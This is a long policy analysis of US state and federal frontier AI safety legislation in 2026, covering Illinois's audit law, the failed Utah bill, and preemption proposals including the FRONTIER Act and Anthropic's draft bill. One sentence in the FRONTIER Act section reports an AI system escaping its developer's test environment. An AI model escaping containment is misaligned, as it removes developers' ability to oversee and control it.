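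The Illinois bill's new requirement is that, from 2028, each developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent firm every year to audit its compliance. Wiener had twice failed to get this in California, with SB 1047 and SB 53. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, supported the Illinois bill because AI companies otherwise "grade their own homework", he said in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

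Secure AI Project's support for the bill is good evidence that it was still trying to pass new laws. The group also helped shape the text. My Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. Legislators clarified who could conduct an audit, what it had to cover and how auditors should protect confidential information. They also postponed the requirement by a year and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act.

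Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The law also protects employees more strongly than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Large developers must run an anonymous system for reporting concerns, give the reporting employee monthly updates and send their directors quarterly summaries.

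Audits solve part of the problem the Midas Project ran into in February. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether the company followed its framework, while an outside group has to guess from public documents. But an auditor cannot do much about a weak framework, because the company still chooses most of its own commitments.

The act is also more vulnerable in court than SB 53, at least on cost. A company could tell a judge exactly what it paid for the audit, which would help it prove a burden on interstate commerce. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the law adds to an emerging patchwork.

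The state laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" implies. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the US AI market, and saw the three states' laws as the start of a national standard built by states. OpenAI also came to favour this approach. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws.

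A state that copies another state's definition also copies its faults. Pritzker signed the act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and Illinois adopted the reporting threshold that California officials later said the attack did not meet. All three states would have to amend their laws to close this gap without creating the inconsistency critics complain about.

Their legislators have at least begun to work together. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in early September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, an Illinois representative who worked on SB 315, jointly called on the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

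### The White House and the Utah bill

Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, is the clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier AI bill. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google executive, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It applied only to models trained with the most computing power and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PYMNTS. A committee approved it unanimously in late January.

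On 12 February, the White House sent Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore a memo that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public three days later. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is a single sentence in which officials called the bill "unfixable" and said they were "categorically opposed" to it. They gave no legal argument and did not mention a lawsuit or a grant.

HB 286 never became law. The memo probably did not start the delay, because the bill had made no progress in the House since the start of February, more than a week before the date on the memo, KUER (2026) reported. But the wider campaign may have started it. White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous few weeks, telling him to drop the bill and that no change would make it acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

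Advocates tried to rescue the bill. News From The States reported that ParentsRISE!, an online safety group, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to move it forward, and complained that the White House had offered no specific objection. In a statement from ARI, Brad Carson accused Sacks of being willing to "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". Carson presented HB 286 mainly as a child protection bill, although much of it dealt with the same risks as SB 53.

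More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states also objected. On 3 March, they asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, citing the order's child safety exception, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The exception gave them no legal protection, but citing it was reasonable because the administration had publicly promised to leave child safety laws alone.

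Billen predicted that states would hold back whatever the courts decided, and Utah supports that prediction better than anything the Task Force has done. In Utah, the administration did not need the Commerce list or a judge because it could appeal to members of the president's own party, who had more reason to listen than the Democrats who control the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois.

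### Whether the order deterred states

A simple count of frontier AI laws suggests that it did not. The table covers four states where a law or bill placed safety or transparency duties on developers of the most capable models. It excludes laws on deepfakes, chatbots or government use of AI.

| State | When Trump signed the order | A year later | Sign of federal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 signed but not yet in force | In force since January 2026 | None visible |
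| New York | RAISE Act passed, awaiting the governor | Signed in a weaker form, effective January 2027 | Possible, but other causes explain the changes |
| Illinois | No frontier AI law | SB 315 signed, effective January 2027 | None visible |
| Utah | No frontier AI law | HB 286 failed | Direct White House opposition |

The number of signed laws rose from one to three, and the newest is the strictest. This contradicts the strongest version of the prediction that fear would stop states from acting. But four cases are too few to establish a national trend, and the three successes all came in states with Democratic governors and legislatures, where defying Trump carries little political risk and may win votes.

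Broader counts of AI laws include more cases but are harder to interpret. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted far more new laws in 2025 than the Transparency Coalition did, so the two must have defined AI laws differently or used different methods to collect them. The gap is large enough to hide a real decline, so 2025 and 2026 can be meaningfully compared only if the same organisation applied the same rules in both years. ABC News reported that many states were still passing AI laws in June 2026, which makes a collapse unlikely but does not rule out a smaller fall.

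Even a consistent count would not show how many bills there would have been without the order. Public interest in AI was growing quickly, so the number could have risen even if the order was holding it down. The Hugging Face attack will make the order's effect harder to judge in 2027, because it may prompt many new bills. The attack had little chance to influence the bills of 2026, since most legislatures had finished their main sessions before July.

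A more informative study would compare states by how much broadband money they stood to lose. If the threat to that money mattered, AI bills should have stalled more often in states like Arkansas than in similar states with less leftover money. Researchers would also have to track changes to each bill's text, because a law still counts toward the total even if its sponsor removed the duties on frontier developers to avoid a fight.

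National totals can be misleading, as Utah shows. Bills there on chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing while HB 286 stalled, News From The States reported. In a national count, Utah would still appear to be busy regulating AI, and HB 286, its only frontier safety bill, would be grouped with the many bills that fail every year for ordinary reasons.

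## The order's request for a preemptive law from Congress

The advocates' main argument against the order was that only Congress, or an agency acting with its permission, can override a state law. In arguing this, they conceded that Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act whenever it has the votes. Section 8 of the order calls for a draft of a law overriding state laws. It had no immediate effect on any state, but it has turned out to be the more lasting threat.

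A preemptive statute would bind all fifty states until it expired or Congress repealed it. By contrast, a successful Task Force lawsuit would remove one state's law, which legislators could often rewrite to meet the judge's objection. A state can also refuse a grant, and the next president can revoke the order. A statute would also make most of the states' best defences irrelevant. Because Congress can regulate interstate commerce directly, states could no longer rely on the FCC's lack of authority over AI or the Supreme Court's narrowing of the dormant commerce clause.

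Congress does face one real limit, which the Supreme Court applied in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A bare moratorium on state AI laws is open to the same objection, though its supporters could answer that it gives developers a right to be free of state rules. A law that sets federal duties for developers and makes those duties exclusive is much harder for a state to defeat in court, and it is also the kind of proposal that safety advocates find easiest to accept.

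Some members of Congress have proposed repealing the order. Repeal would end the Task Force's mandate, the Commerce list and the grant conditions, but the Justice Department could still sue states under its ordinary powers, and Congress could still preempt their laws. Trump could also veto a repeal, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The White House framework

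The White House published its four-page recommendation in March 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it covers seven subjects: child protection, effects on communities and infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and preemption. The recommendation has no separate heading for catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Officials asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. They wanted to bar states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reported. Such a law would almost certainly override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they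 regulate the companies that train models.

This is essentially the commerce clause argument, made to Congress instead of a judge. It is much stronger there because Congress doesn't have to prove that a state law's burden clearly exceeds its benefits. AI development crosses state lines, which is a reason for a national rule, but that doesn't determine how strict the rule should be.

States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The words "general applicability" could exclude many laws. A ban on all fraud, with or without AI, would survive, but a law written specifically for AI chatbots might not, even if its purpose was to protect children.

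Senator Marsha Blackburn had released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March, shortly before the framework appeared. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repealing Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. The House made the first serious offer to the safety groups.

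### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reported that two more members from each party joined them. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, had persuaded her.

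For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and submit to regular assessments by government-approved outside auditors, called independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body that tests models, would have become a regulator with $100 million a year in funding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says many of the safety provisions were taken from the state laws, with some important adjustments.

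Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad. Some commentators believed that only the three frontier AI laws, in California, New York and Illinois, would be preempted. Bullock doubted that a court would agree, for two reasons.

The definition of "development" covered everything a developer does to a model before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough. The word "specifically" was also a problem, because no existing preemption statute uses it in this way. A judge could ask only whether a state law mentions development in its text, but courts have usually looked at how a state law works in practice. For example, California once banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk to slaughter.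 In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the ban functioned as a command to slaughterhouses, which a federal law protected from additional state rules.

By the same logic, a state could not save a law about training by rewriting it as a law about sales or deployment. On Bullock's reading, the laws fall into three groups:

- The draft would almost certainly preempt the three frontier AI laws, California's training data law, Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.
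- It might preempt child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, if companies could comply only by retraining their models.
- It would leave generally applicable laws alone, and probably some laws about what companies do with a model after release.

Bullock was even more concerned about laws that states had not yet passed. Legislators had meant SB 53 and its successors as a foundation, and growing risks would probably make stronger laws possible in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The draft would have blocked those too. Congress might then have left a 2026 compromise in place indefinitely, since federal AI laws have been much harder to pass than state ones.

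Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft almost immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry groups also opposed it, so not all of its critics wanted stricter rules. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft failed to meet "the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this criticism unfair because almost every other federal bill was far less ambitious.

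Bullock also argued that doing nothing had become dangerous. On 12 June, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials were improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and they gave the company no due process. State laws could not solve that problem, because only the federal government has the expertise and legal authority to manage national security risks, and it would need time to build a competent regulator.

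### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors said the bill would spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident companies should have to disclose.

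The act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and sorts developers into tiers. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each must do:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual compliance audit, and report risks from internal use |
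| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Also retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

These duties go beyond SB 53. A federal official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own. Bullock had complained that xAI could comply with the California law by publishing a cursory document. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a provisional finding and up to 90 days on a final one, and renewing it would require a new finding.

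The summary also lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, without mentioning injury. If the full definition is that broad, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which California officials said SB 53 did not cover.

Section 9 would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets, so the word "new" apparently doesn't protect existing laws. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchasing. Colorado's law on automated decisions would therefore probably survive, and so might California's training data law, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections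 also fall outside the three areas, which matters because the summary describes no federal protection to replace them.

States would lose the power to write these rules but could still enforce them. A state attorney general who opted in would receive developers' reports and could sue for the federal penalties, so Bonta could have a stronger law to enforce than he does now.

Several groups that had criticised the June draft responded more favourably to the act. In *What They’re Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, judged it "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained, and he stopped short of endorsing it. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now considered it the strongest federal frontier bill so far and said it built on the work of California,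 New York and Illinois. Trahan's office collected these statements to promote the bill, so they don't show how many groups opposed it.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. The act gives Commerce 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing auditors. If the state laws stopped applying on the day the act took effect, developers could face weaker oversight for at least six months. That period could easily be longer, given how late Commerce is with its list of onerous state laws.

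Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic had supported SB 53, and in June it told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating privately to congressional offices, and safety advocates who had expected Anthropic to be an ally were furious.

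The bill would displace the same three frontier AI laws as the FRONTIER Act and would spare child safety laws. It offered different terms in return, as Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Outside evaluators would assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

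Commerce could not suspend a dangerous model on its own either. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

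The bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. The clause could have given OpenAI an argument against some of the orders Bonta might seek in his public nuisance case.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since the Fable 5 episode gave Anthropic good reason to fear an administration that could shut down its products without a hearing. But the FRONTIER Act also has safeguards against this, including expiry dates, an expedited hearing and judicial review. It lets officials act before a judge has ruled, which makes more sense for a risk that is by definition imminent. Hashim did find some improvements in Anthropic's bill, such as its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated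 AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because, in his view, a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would settle for.

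In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He conceded in a post, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the document as what looked like a complete bill. He now wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a floor that states could exceed. He promised to support mandatory testing and audits, access for evaluators similar to that of employees, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

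If Anthropic keeps to this, it will ask for less preemption than the FRONTIER Act contains. A true floor would let Illinois keep its audits and let California adopt the wider reporting duty that LawAI has recommended. But "mainly" leaves room for exceptions, and Amodei's post is not legislative text. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that his proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

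### What the groups would accept

The 2026 proposals differ in how much state law they would remove, and just as much in what they would replace it with.

| Proposal | State laws that would fall | State laws that would survive | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | General laws, zoning, states' own use of AI | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
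| House draft (June) | Laws "specifically regulating" development, for three years | General laws, some rules on released models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, child safety laws, rules on deployment and use | Stronger versions of the same duties, plus emergency orders |
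| Anthropic's bill (October) | Frontier AI laws, plus state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws | Unlicensed evaluators, with court orders to block a model |
| Amodei's position (December) | Few, if federal rules are a true floor | Stricter state laws | Mandatory tests and audits, waiting periods |

Economic Security California Action, another sponsor of SB 53, rejected preemption outright when Trump signed the order. EPIC would accept a federal law only if it set minimum requirements that states could add to. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act conflicts with both positions, regardless of the merits of the rest of the bill.

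The record partly supports them. Governors signed three frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress passed none. States can also correct one another's mistakes, as Illinois did when it added the audits that California had dropped. A federal standard also depends on the people who run it, and Bullock, who favours one, acknowledged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

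The main objection to refusing any preemption is that states cannot fully regulate AI developers on their own. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. Bullock feared that this would reward lenient auditors, and doubted that any state government could run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere. Refusal also makes strong federal duties harder to pass, because Republicans who want a single national rulebook have little reason to vote for those duties without one.

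On the other side, LawAI has set the clearest terms. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), published before the order, argued that Congress cannot settle the division of power over AI all at once. By July 2026 this had become a proposal for one-to-one preemption, under which Congress could displace state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports if it enacted robust federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock expected most AI safety advocates to support such a trade or stay neutral, and the response to the FRONTIER Act partly matched that expectation. Scott Wiener's suggestion that SB 53 become the national standard also falls on this side, although it would set a lower bar than the FRONTIER Act.

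Encode's position is less clear. In July, Calvin called the FRONTIER Act a step in the right direction, and in October he attacked Anthropic's bill, though both bills would displace the law his organisation had sponsored. His objections to Anthropic's bill were mainly about its weak federal powers and new limits on courts, which suggests that Encode will consider a trade but has not committed to one.

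Groups willing to accept preemption in exchange for federal safety rules also want a federal system that can change. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress preempts many state safety laws, it should at least create a regime "that can evolve in time". The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department update requirements by rule. Under Anthropic's bill, only another act of Congress could strengthen the requirements, and states could not set stronger ones in the meantime.

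Any such trade is legally risky because a federal duty to publish a safety framework would face much the same First Amendment objections as SB 53. If a court struck down the federal duty but left the preemption clause standing, neither federal nor state law would require developers to publish a framework. Congress could prevent this by specifying that the state laws take effect again if a court blocks their federal replacements.

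Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December. Its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not become law by then. The RAISE Act and the first duties in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.
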